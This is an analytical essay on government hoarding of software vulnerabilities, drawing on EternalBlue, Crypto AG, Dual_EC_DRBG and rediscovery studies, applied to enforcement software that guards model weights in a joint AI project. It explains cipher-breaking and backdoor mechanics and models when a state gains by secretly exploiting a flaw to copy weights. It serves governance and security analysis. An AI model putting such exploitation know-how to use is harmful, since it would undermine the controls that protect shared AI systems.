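Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly blamed governments that stockpile vulnerabilities and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. However, the patch had been available for 59 days when the attack began. The health service's technology agency had told organisations to install it in alerts on 17 March and 28 April, and the National Audit Office concluded that infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures.

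Early disclosure would not have removed the danger either. In October 2008 Microsoft patched a different flaw in Windows networking, and within weeks somebody had released Conficker, a program that used the flaw to infect millions of unpatched computers. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited in 2012, somebody might have studied the patch and attacked users who had not yet installed it.

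Even so, retention made the outcome worse in at least two ways. First, it gave users less time to update, and far more computers had missed updates for 59 days than would have missed them for five years. Second, it delayed the fix for Windows XP users until after WannaCry had started. Microsoft still supported XP in 2012, so they would have received the fix with their ordinary updates, but free support had ended by March 2017, and Microsoft offered them a public patch only once the attack was under way. This second point deserves limited weight because the security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it tracked ran Windows 7, which did have a patch in March.

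Keeping the flaw secret also led to the exploit that WannaCry used. NSA specialists had refined it over years, and once the Shadow Brokers published it, WannaCry's makers could copy it without understanding the flaw. With only a patch to work from, they would have had the difficult task of building an exploit themselves. WannaCry seems to have needed both the leak and computers that had not been updated. Disclosure in 2012 would probably have prevented most of the damage, though not every attack on the same flaw.

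A rival may not have needed the theft to get such tools. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese-linked group was using a version of a related NSA tool by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tool from traffic it recorded during NSA attacks. A state that uses a secret flaw may therefore reveal to its targets how to exploit it.

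The patching argument would be weaker in a joint AI project. Hundreds of millions of Windows computers belonged to people who installed updates in their own time, whereas the enforcement software would run in a limited number of data centres. Short operating licences like those in the flexHEG proposal could force hosts to install an update within days of its approval. Most of the danger would then come before disclosure, since no patch can recover weights already stolen.

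A more direct parallel is that an American agency decided alone to keep the flaw secret, and hospitals in Britain, one of the closest intelligence partners of the United States, suffered some of the harm.

### AI and the case for a new process

Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will soon discover far more of them. Daniel helped run that process under Obama. *Bugmageddon?* reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

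The charter's procedure would be hard to follow if AI systems found many flaws at once. If an agency's system found 500 serious flaws in a month, ten departments and agencies would have five business days to decide which ones mattered to their work, and a board that meets monthly would have to settle the disputes. The annual review also looks slow. It makes sense if rivals are unlikely to find the same flaw within a year, but researchers have published very different estimates of that likelihood. If several governments can run similar models over the same code every few weeks, a decision made months earlier may rest on an outdated estimate.

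An agency with 50 ways into a system loses little by disclosing one, so an abundance of flaws should make disclosure easier. But abundance also makes each disclosure less useful, because fixing one flaw does little for defenders if an adversary can use the other 49. In that case, the government would need to disclose flaws in large batches to make much difference.

Large batches of patches also create problems. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July 2026, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. After failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November, Hendrix and Faler suggested that the rush to patch was itself breaking things. The charter requires agencies to consider whether users will install a patch, so an official who wanted to keep a flaw secret could now argue, with some evidence, that the people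 who install patches have no time for another one.

According to Lawfare, the US government's cybersecurity agency was considering the reverse approach in May 2026, cutting the usual deadline for patching actively exploited flaws on government systems from three weeks to as little as three days. The White House has since set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI discovers, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that governments, software makers and infrastructure operators have to coordinate disclosure, both within each country and internationally.

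Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects that widespread vulnerabilities may again cause more incidents than deception does. Healey recalls working at an investment bank in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm crippled internet traffic. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched its systems. A joint AI project could disconnect its data centres in the same way. This would keep out criminals and outside states, but would do little to stop a host country that already had access to the building.

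The flood may be less severe for the project's own code, because enforcement software could be far smaller than Windows and members could search every version with the best available AI systems before approving it. But all members would run similar searches, so if the review missed a flaw, several of them might find it at about the same time, after a new model came out. Each would then have to guess whether the others had found it too.

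### Applying the charter to a joint AI project

Suppose that, in a project built to Forethought's plan, the NSA finds a flaw that lets a data centre's operator copy the decrypted weights. No partner knows about the flaw, and no agreement exempts it, so it goes to the American agencies for review.

Several of the charter's defensive questions would favour keeping the flaw secret. Few people use the product, and an attacker would need access to one of a small number of guarded buildings, so the flaw looks much less urgent than EternalBlue, which the NSA kept for more than five years. But these questions suit software that millions of strangers use, and they don't account for a case where the few people with access are the governments that the software is supposed to restrain.

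The questions about consequences and patching favour disclosure, because theft of the weights would do severe and irreversible harm, and the members could install a fix on nearly every machine. American agencies would also worry that a partner might use the same flaw at its own data centre. But they might be able to reduce the risk at American sites without telling anyone, for example by adding guards and network monitoring, though this would leave the partners' copies of the weights exposed.

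Operational value could outweigh all of this. An agency that gives up a flaw can usually turn to another flaw or a human source, but it would have no lawful way to get unilateral control of the weights, because the project's purpose is to prevent that. If the weights belonged to a system that could do most economically useful work, an agency could claim an overriding national interest with more justification than for almost any Windows exploit.

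The strongest reason against keeping the flaw secret would come from the list's single question about international relations. If the partners found out, the project could end and alliances that the United States needs for other reasons could suffer. But the question only covers that possibility, and officials might think it unlikely because attestations would not reveal the flaw. The list has no separate question about harm to partners who never find out.

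The decision would therefore depend mainly on three things: the value of sole control over the weights, the chance that a partner would find the same flaw, and the chance that the partners would learn of the concealment. If a partner seemed likely to find the flaw, even a selfish government would have reason to disclose it, since half of the data centres would be in other countries. If an agency was confident that it alone had found the flaw, it could easily justify keeping it secret under the criteria.

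No partner would take part in that decision. All ten members of the American board are American departments or agencies, and the State Department can raise foreign interests only as one of the ten. British officials make the British decisions. Canada and Australia, which are also founders in Forethought's sketch, have published their procedures, and neither procedure gives a foreign government a vote. Partners can influence decisions only toward secrecy, because a government can forbid disclosure of a flaw it supplied but can't demand disclosure of one that puts its computers at risk.

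The founders could agree by treaty to report every flaw in the enforcement software to one another within, say, 24 hours, and to keep such flaws out of their national equities processes. American agencies would then no longer decide whether to disclose them. America's partners would still have trouble checking that the agencies complied, since the published figures omit both the flaws that the board keeps secret and those that never reach it.

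## Crypto AG and the Maximator alliance: weak cipher machines sold to partners

The NSA built EternalBlue on a mistake by Microsoft. In an earlier operation, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and deliberately weakened its products. Governments used these machines to encrypt messages to their embassies and armed forces. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation that draws on both agencies' internal histories of the operation, reports that more than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

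### How two intelligence agencies bought the company

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded Crypto AG, had close ties to the United States, which had used his machines in the Second World War. In 1951 he dined in Washington with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, and agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved and older, weaker ones to everyone else. In 1967 the company brought out its first fully electronic machine, whose inner workings came entirely from the NSA.

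Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970, and the CIA received half the shares eight days later, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The BND held the other half. The two agencies paid about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. The Germans left after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and the publicity made them fear exposure. On 9 September 1993 they agreed to sell their half to the CIA for $17 million, and the CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994. The company's owners broke it up in 2018. Journalists in Germany, Switzerland and the United States revealed the arrangement in February 2020.

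### A keystream that only looked random

A cipher machine of this kind combines each message with a keystream, a long series of apparently random characters that it generates from a secret setting. The receiver's machine has the same setting and can reverse the process. In the 1960s, Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realized that a carefully designed circuit could produce a keystream that looked random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The agency still had to intercept the messages, but breaking them sometimes took seconds instead of months. Crypto AG also made secure versions for friendly governments.

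A repeating pattern is only one possible weakness. Many electronic machines built their keystream from shift registers, circuits that produce a long sequence of ones and zeros from a secret starting position. For example, a machine might have three registers, each with a million possible starting positions, and at every step output whichever digit at least two of them show. The output has equal numbers of ones and zeros on average, but it matches any one register about three-quarters of the time, while a wrong guess at that register's starting position produces a sequence that matches only about half the time. An attacker who has a stretch of keystream, perhaps from guessing a message's standard opening, can therefore test each register separately. This takes at most three million attempts, compared with 10¹⁸ to try every combination of positions.

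This is called a correlation attack. Jacobs (2020) reports in *Maximator* that intelligence agencies commonly used it before academics published it in the late 1980s.

### What the Maximator members told each other

Maximator is an alliance of five European countries that intercept foreign communications. Denmark proposed it in 1976 and started it with Sweden and Germany. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. Jacobs, a Dutch professor of computer security, was the first to describe the alliance publicly, relying on three independent sources in Dutch intelligence and some documents. A German newspaper later published a BND employee's handwritten note about the alliance. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) discusses that note.

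All five members met to divide up the work of interception, and they exchanged the encrypted messages they collected. They discussed codebreaking only in pairs. The BND told its partners which algorithms the weakened machines used, the equivalent of disclosing a software vulnerability, and each partner then had to work out how to exploit them. Members did not normally share these methods, known as solutions, though they occasionally passed on long-term keys. Each member also decrypted messages itself, so that no partner could feed it invented ones.

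The BND also concealed from its partners that it and the CIA owned Crypto AG. An internal German document says the partners learned the cryptographic details but not who ran the company. Sweden must have known more, because the Americans had kept it informed from the beginning and Swedish intelligence later recommended a mathematician to design the weaknesses.

Knowledge of the machines' weaknesses also spread outside the alliance. Argentina's navy and diplomats used Crypto AG machines, and the Dutch could read their messages before the Falklands War began in 1982. A source directly involved told Jacobs that a Dutch specialist went to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked, but left the British to find the solution themselves. A BND account says instead that Britain got the solution from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that Britain may have asked both and that the Dutch answered first.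 When Argentina discovered that somebody was reading its messages, it began changing its keys every hour instead of every three days, which gave codebreakers much less text per key.

A joint AI project could contain similar circles. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's sketch belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Germany and the Netherlands belong to Maximator. Only Japan and South Korea are in neither, and South Korea was one of Crypto AG's largest customers in 1981. If a patch needed signatures from six of the nine founders, the Five Eyes could share knowledge of a flaw among themselves and then block its repair without outside help.

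### Allies among the targets

The agencies spied on partners, including Italy, Greece, Spain and Turkey, all members of NATO during at least part of the operation. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, write that the CIA and BND agreed to protect only their own countries plus Sweden and Switzerland. In the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agencies' histories probably overstate the operation's success in places. They suggest that the machines helped expose Libya's part in the 1986 bombing of a Berlin nightclub, but Dutch codebreakers told Jacobs they had never seen Libyan messages from Crypto AG equipment.

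The Germans often objected to American enthusiasm for spying on allies, and the two agencies could not agree on whether to sell Turkey weakened machines. The Americans bypassed the BND and asked the electronics company Philips, through the Dutch agency responsible for secure communications, to make a weakened version of its Aroflex machine for Turkey. Philips did so. The Dutch agency kept this from the country's codebreakers for several years, so when Maximator partners asked why unfamiliar encrypted messages were coming out of Turkey, the codebreakers did not know.

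Turkey also had the standard Aroflex for messages to its NATO partners. The Americans had weakened the machine Turkey used internally but left the standard version secure, which protected alliance messages, including their own. Enforcement software in a joint AI project would be more like the NATO machine, because every host would depend on it. A member that planted a flaw in the software would also expose its own data centres, which should deter any state that could not protect those centres by other means.

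In Switzerland, too, one part of the government kept the secret from another. GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, investigated the case. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the foreign intelligence service had learned in 1993 who owned Crypto AG and had set out to break the weak machines itself. When the federal police investigated the company in 1994, the service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind it. No Swiss defence minister learned the truth until 2019. A treaty requiring members of a joint project to report flaws would face the same difficulty, because ministers could sincerely declare that they knew of none while one of their agencies was using one.

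### How well the secret held

The CIA and BND kept proof of their ownership from the public for almost 50 years, but they could not prevent suspicion. Peter Frutiger, a Crypto AG engineer, suspected German intelligence in the 1970s, and in 1982 James Bamford described the American connection in a book about the NSA. Hans Bühler, the salesman whom Iran had jailed for nine months, went to the Swiss press after his release. The Baltimore Sun published more details in 1995. Yet the security expert Schneier (2008) still wrote in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* that the truth was unknown.

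After the Bühler affair, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Dover and Aldrich write that customers stayed because new machines were expensive and might be no safer, and because some governments worried more about their neighbours than about the United States. Pakistan, for example, mainly wanted to keep its messages from India. Members of a joint AI project might also stay despite suspicions about its shared software if leaving meant losing access to its model.

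According to a BND document, Denmark, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden also learned about the weaknesses. Switzerland found out later. By 2012 the BND believed that the Soviet Union had benefited too. A former Soviet codebreaker told German journalists that during the Lebanon crisis in the 1980s, Moscow had read the messages that Greece's ambassador sent home on a Crypto AG machine. If so, a weakness that Western agencies had planted let NATO's main adversary read a NATO member's diplomatic messages.

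Fifty years should not be taken as typical. Some operations may have failed early and quietly, while others may still be secret.

### Planted weakness or honest mistake?

Around 1979 the CIA and BND recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician Sweden had recommended, to design weaknesses that would be harder to notice. The agencies required that rigged algorithms pass the usual statistical tests and that the company be able to pass off any weakness somebody found as a programming or human error. When Argentina complained in 1982, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler. He assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying.

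Customers and engineers sometimes noticed that a machine was weak. Syria complained, and Frutiger repaired its machines, apparently without permission. The NSA then protested that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and Crypto AG fired Frutiger in 1977. Two other engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli, worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text, but they couldn't tell who wanted it to be weak. When a manager admitted that the company was not entirely free to do as it wished, the engineers assumed he meant German government restrictions.

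Switzerland made the most thorough known attempt to settle the question. In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto AG told the federal police that the company was deliberately weakening machines for export. The army's signals office proposed examining one, but it took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later, its specialists reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuits did not match the user documentation, but this could have been due to sabotage or just a careless manual. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, and only two could describe any alleged manipulation.

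Blaming human error was plausible because governments did make serious errors. Turkey's French machines used a one-time pad, which is unbreakable if the random key is as long as the message and never repeated. But Turkey ran its key tapes in a loop, so several foreign agencies could read the messages. Belgium replaced its secure Aroflex machines with a weakened commercial version for diplomatic messages, and Jacobs says it did so voluntarily.

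The members of a joint project could patch a flaw without knowing whether somebody had planted it, but punishing the culprit would be harder. If a programmer from one member state had left out a check, that state could call it an oversight, and the faulty code alone would rarely prove that it was deliberate.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspicious design that anyone could read

Publishing a design does not always remove this doubt. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption software uses for its keys. The NSA had promoted it. The method relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen.

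At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs all but 16 bits of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate. It then multiplies P by s and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that if whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ, that person could predict all later output from about 32 bytes. They could try the roughly 65,000 possible values of the missing bits to recover the point sQ, then multiply it by d to get sP, which gives the next secret number.

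Anyone could verify this argument, but nobody could prove that the NSA had d, because calculating d from P and Q is infeasible. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to an NSA backdoor. That month NIST advised against using the method, which it later withdrew. Others could also use the possible backdoor. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced the company's Q.

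Members of a joint project could avoid this particular problem by generating such constants together, for instance from random numbers that each member commits to before seeing the others'. Then no member could choose P and Q to fit a secret d.

### What members could check that customers could not

Crypto AG's customers bought finished machines from a single supplier and could not inspect the full design or build the machines themselves. Members of a joint AI project could instead demand the source code and reproducible builds. Similar access would probably have exposed some of Crypto AG's weaknesses, since Caflisch and Spörndli found them by studying how the machines worked. The two-bloc processor design described earlier would also make secret flaws harder to introduce, as long as the blocs did not cooperate as the CIA and BND did.

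Switzerland's own purchases are a closer comparison. Its specialists could examine machines that Crypto AG made in the country and sometimes influence their design. GPDel concluded that the company had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, although another supplier had sold them insecure equipment. It also concluded that the skills needed to check a cipher machine are inseparable from those needed to break one. In a joint project, the members best able to review the enforcement software would therefore also be best at exploiting any flaws they found, and a member without such experts would have to trust those members' findings.

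Spying on encrypted messages is also easier to hide than taking control of a computer. The NSA could record radio signals and decrypt them without touching the customer's machine. To misuse enforcement software, a member would usually have to send it a request or run code on it, which gives partners at least some chance of finding traces.

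## How long a secret flaw stays secret, and when a state gains by keeping it

Unlike Crypto AG's customers, the members of a joint AI project would all have the source code, so a member that keeps a flaw secret has to consider how soon a partner will find it too. The partner may then use the flaw first, which can turn an advantage into a danger. Two American studies from 2017 estimated the rate of rediscovery, one at about 6% a year and the other at about 13%. The difference could change whether a government that weighs these odds keeps a flaw secret.

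### Two studies of rediscovery

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research institute RAND, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private group of specialists. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They counted an exploit as dead once somebody outside the group had published the flaw it used.

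*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) for the 127 exploits with a clear status and a known date of discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Flaws in open code had an expected life of 6.5 years and flaws in closed code 6.9, a difference well within the margin of error. So giving every member the code doesn't guarantee that one of them will soon notice a flaw.

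To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who reviews the collection every 12 months and throws out whatever has become public. In the median year, the owner would throw out 5.76% of the collection. With a review every 90 days, the median was 0.87% per review. Over the 14 years, about 40% of the exploits became public.

These figures don't fit together well. If exploits live 6.9 years on average and face a constant risk, as the estimate of their average life assumes, then 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, should die each year. Part of the gap comes from using a median, which can stay the same even if many exploits die in a few of the years. The yearly reviews also included exploits whose fate was unknown and exploits that had stopped working because a software maker rewrote the code for unrelated reasons, while the survival estimate excluded both groups. The same records support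 a yearly death rate of 6% or 13%, depending on the method.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public data instead. It drew on 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, that people had reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party had independently reported it, which was true of 12.7% of the flaws: 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable because it rests on only 57 flaws and the project's records omit known duplicates. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

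Those percentages come from a corrected version. The first version, from July 2017, had higher rates for both browsers because it counted some repeat reports from the same source. In it, Herr and colleagues also suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the NSA was keeping and others had rediscovered. They dropped this estimate in October and wrote that no public research shows how the flaws a government holds differ from everyone else's.

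### Why the yearly rates differ

The exploits in the RAND collection were probably harder to find than the flaws Herr and colleagues counted. Specialists had chosen the exploits for use in operations, whereas Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that a researcher reported, even if nobody could easily exploit it. Flaws that are harder to find do seem to be rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that its users rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in the most severe category and 28.1% in the next category.

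The studies also observed flaws for different lengths of time. Ablon and Bogart could follow an exploit for years, but duplicate reports mostly stop once the maker releases a patch. More than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. People rediscovered 6.9% of the Chrome flaws in that month. At that pace, they would have rediscovered 58% in a year without patches. The pace would probably have slowed, because people find the easiest flaws first, but the records can't show by how much. Herr and colleagues describe their figures as yearly rates, but the true rate for a flaw that stays unpatched all year could be well above 13%.

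A hoarding state needs to know how often rival services find the same flaws and also keep them secret, which neither study quite measured. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry about these rivals, but Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public. Counts of duplicate reports also miss these rivals, since somebody who wants to use a flaw doesn't report it. The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked offer a small direct test. According to Herr and colleagues, somebody had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in that leak, but five cases are too few to give a rate.

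Enforcement software would differ from browsers and Windows. A rival's chance of finding a particular flaw is roughly the share of the program's flaws that it finds. If a large program has 1,000 equally obscure flaws and a rival finds 60, the chance is 6%. If a small, carefully reviewed program has only four and the rival finds two, the chance is 50%. A short program may therefore contain few flaws worth keeping secret, and a rival would be more likely to find each of them.

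### What AI has changed since 2017

Both studies describe people working with the tools available at the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of duplicate finds for 2025 or 2026, so the newer evidence on rediscovery is only indirect.

In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues studied 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022. The longest-lived kinds, in business and home network equipment and similar systems, lasted about three years on average. They measured each flaw's life from the last major release before its discovery until its patch, so the average doesn't show that lifespans have halved since the earlier RAND study. The study does show that states plan for flaws to expire. They estimated that the Marine Corps would need between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons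 working.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover. One large source of new finds is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from the project, but only 126 had become published entries in the main public catalogue of flaws.

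Some of the other findings may be trivial, and some may be waiting for patches. Either way, if a state hoarding a flaw checks only what has become public, as the imagined owner in the RAND study does, it could believe its secret is safe when someone else has already found the same flaw but not published it.

Rival states are also searching for flaws. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google has documented groups working for China, North Korea and Russia that use AI in this search. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. Attackers also often exploit a flaw before its maker can fix it. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, finds that the first attack comes an average of seven days before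 the patch.

The security company VulnCheck is more sceptical. In the first half of 2026 it identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, and it could confirm attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Patrick Garrity, who wrote its report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. The low share is a fair reason to doubt predictions of a wave of attacks, but it is little evidence about how often secret flaws are rediscovered, because a state could find a partner's secret flaw with AI and leave it unused for years.

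How much the yearly rate of rediscovery has risen depends on which programs the new finds are in. Hendrix and Faler reported that publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. If finds doubled in each program, a 6% chance of rediscovery would become about 12%. If people mostly used AI to search software that nobody had searched before, the rate for well-studied programs might hardly have changed. A joint project's enforcement software would be well studied, since every member would have a reason to search it.

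### When to use a secret flaw

A state that keeps a flaw must also decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of this choice. In the model, the choice depends on the stakes, meaning how much the state would gain by using the exploit this year, and on two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that an unused exploit will still work next year. Stealth is the chance that an exploit used now will still work next year.

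Using the exploit brings this year's stakes plus whatever the exploit is worth next year, if it survives being used. Waiting brings only next year's worth, but with a better chance of survival. Let W be the exploit's expected worth and w the discount on gains that come a year later. The state should then use the exploit when

stakes ≥ w × (persistence − stealth) × W.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9. With persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, waiting is worth 0.72W and using the exploit is worth the roll plus 0.36W. Suppose the state waits on a 1 or 2 and uses the exploit on a 3 or more. The rolls it acts on average 4.5, so W = ⅓(0.72W) + ⅔(4.5 + 0.36W), which gives W = 5.77. Under the rule, the state should act when the roll exceeds 0.36W, or 2.08, so acting on a 3 or more is the best policy.

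The stakes of international crises are less evenly spread than the numbers on a die, because the rare big crises matter far more than the rest. Suppose the stakes in any year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and partners are sure to notice and fix the flaw after one use, so stealth is zero. With persistence of 0.8, the state should wait for stakes of 16 or 32. If better searching by its rivals cuts persistence to 0.3, the state should use the exploit whenever the stakes are 4 or more. It would then use the exploit in four years out of six instead of two.

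Axelrod and Iliev anticipated this effect when they wrote that, as the market for zero-days grows, more searching makes each exploit less valuable and its owner less patient. They assumed persistence close to 1 for browser flaws because data showed that people rediscovered only 3–5% of them in three years. That assumption looks out of date now that AI is searching the same code.

The historical cases are suggestive but can't test the model properly, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew the outcomes when they estimated stealth and persistence. One case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It needed four zero-days at once, and a patch for any of them might have weakened it, so its makers had good reason to act early. Another is China's 2010 halt to rare-earth exports to Japan, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97%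 of the world's rare-earth exports, and its customers had been content to depend on it. After the halt, they invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted a threat on a minor quarrel when it would have stayed effective for years.

The stakes in a joint AI project would tend to rise as the project trained stronger models, rather than vary at random. A member with a persistent exploit would therefore have a reason to wait for the next model. If it feared that someone else would find the same flaw, it might settle for copying the current one.

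### Why two rivals do not both disclose

Axelrod and Iliev study one state's choice and leave out how its target reacts. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, a 2010 paper by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, models two rival states that use the same software. Each state either stockpiles the flaws it finds or reports them to the maker. If either reports a flaw, the maker fixes it for both and each scores 0. A state that holds the flaw alone scores 1 − δ and its rival −1 − δ, where δ is the harm to each country from leaving its computers open to criminals. If both stockpile the flaw, the threats cancel out and each scores −δ. A state that finds a flaw doesn't know whether the other already has it.

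Suppose each state expects the other to report every flaw it finds. If one state stockpiles a flaw and its rival also finds it, the rival reports it and the stockpiler gets 0, the same as it would get by reporting. If the rival never finds the flaw, the stockpiler gains 1 − δ. Stockpiling can't do worse than reporting and may do better. Mutual reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium (neither state gains by changing its choice alone) only in the extreme case δ = 1.

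When the two states are equally skilled, both stockpile if δ is below one-third, and one reports while the other stockpiles if δ is above one-third. Moore and colleagues built a second game in which states use their exploits to attack, and mutual reporting is never an equilibrium in that game.

They then let the rediscovery rate, r, vary separately from the states' skill. If two states are equally skilled, the payoffs imply that both stockpile as long as δ is no greater than (1 − r)/(1 + r). At r = 0.1, which was near the best estimate in 2010, that limit is 0.82, so even severe public harm would not persuade either state to report. The limit falls to 0.33 at r = 0.5 and 0.05 at r = 0.9. More rediscovery therefore makes reporting more likely, but unless rediscovery is certain, a state that trusts its rival to report everything still does better by stockpiling.

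Moore and colleagues assume that a state can't repair its own computers while leaving its rival's open. This would fit a joint AI project unusually well, because a member couldn't patch its own machines without changing the fingerprint they report to the others. But the model has only two players, patches arrive at once, and nobody is rewarded for reporting a flaw or punished for hoarding one, though a treaty could provide for both.

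### A worked example with seven members

Consider one member of the seven-member project described earlier, deciding whether to keep a flaw for the coming year. With made-up numbers, it keeps the flaw if

uV − cL − dP > B.

Here u is the chance that the member will use the flaw, and V is what using it would be worth. The chance that a partner finds the flaw is c, and L is the resulting loss. The chance that the others catch the member hoarding the flaw is d, and P is the penalty. B is the reward for reporting it.

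Suppose u = 0.1, V = L = 100, d = 0.05, P = 40 and B = 2. The possible use is then worth 10 and the expected penalty is 2, so the state gains by keeping the flaw secret only if c is below 0.06. If six partners search independently and each has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.11, which is above that limit.

| Chance that a partner finds the flaw (c) | Basis | Value of keeping it | Choice when reporting earns 2 |
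|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | Yearly rate from Ablon and Bogart | 2.3 | Keep |
| 0.11 | Six independent partners at 2% each | −3 | Report |
| 0.127 | Overall rate from Herr and colleagues | −4.7 | Report |
| 0.20 | Faster searching with AI, assumed | −12 | Report |

A government that trusted the lower estimate would narrowly favor keeping the flaw secret, and one that trusted the higher estimate would report it. Small changes in the partners' skill matter as much. If each partner had a 1% chance instead of 2%, c would be just under 0.059 and the government would gain by keeping the flaw secret.

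However, partners would probably not search independently. If all six ran the same AI model over the same code, they might all find the flaw or all miss it. With a 2% chance that the model finds it, c would be 0.02 instead of 0.11, and the member would keep the flaw secret. But a member that had found the flaw with that model would know the model can find it, and its partners' chance of finding it might be 50% or more. A member that had planted the flaw, as the CIA and BND did in Crypto AG's machines, could reasonably assume a much lower chance. A state may therefore learn more about the risk from how it came by a flaw than from any average based on browsers.

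Detection is another weak point, since attestation doesn't show who knows about a flaw. With c at 0.02 and d at 0.05, the penalty would have to reach 120, more than the flaw is worth to its user, before a state gained by reporting it. If d were 0.01, the penalty would have to reach 600. Partners might not impose such a penalty on a member that hosts half of the data centres. Raising the reward from 2 to 6 would have the same effect as the penalty of 120, though paying for flaws creates other problems, as bug bounties show.

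A member that expects to leave the project is even harder to influence. It may be much more likely to use the flaw, and its partners will have less power to punish it after it leaves. If u rises to 0.5 and P falls to zero, keeping the flaw is worth 30 even when c is 0.20. The member may also lose less from a partner's use of the flaw if it no longer relies on the shared system. Partners would therefore have the most reason to search the code again when a member starts talking about leaving.

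### Does AI make hoarding pointless?

If every member can use a capable model to search the enforcement software for flaws, a flaw may stay secret for weeks instead of years. With c at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, keeping the flaw secret for a year would be worth −42, so any member that understood the risk would report it at once.

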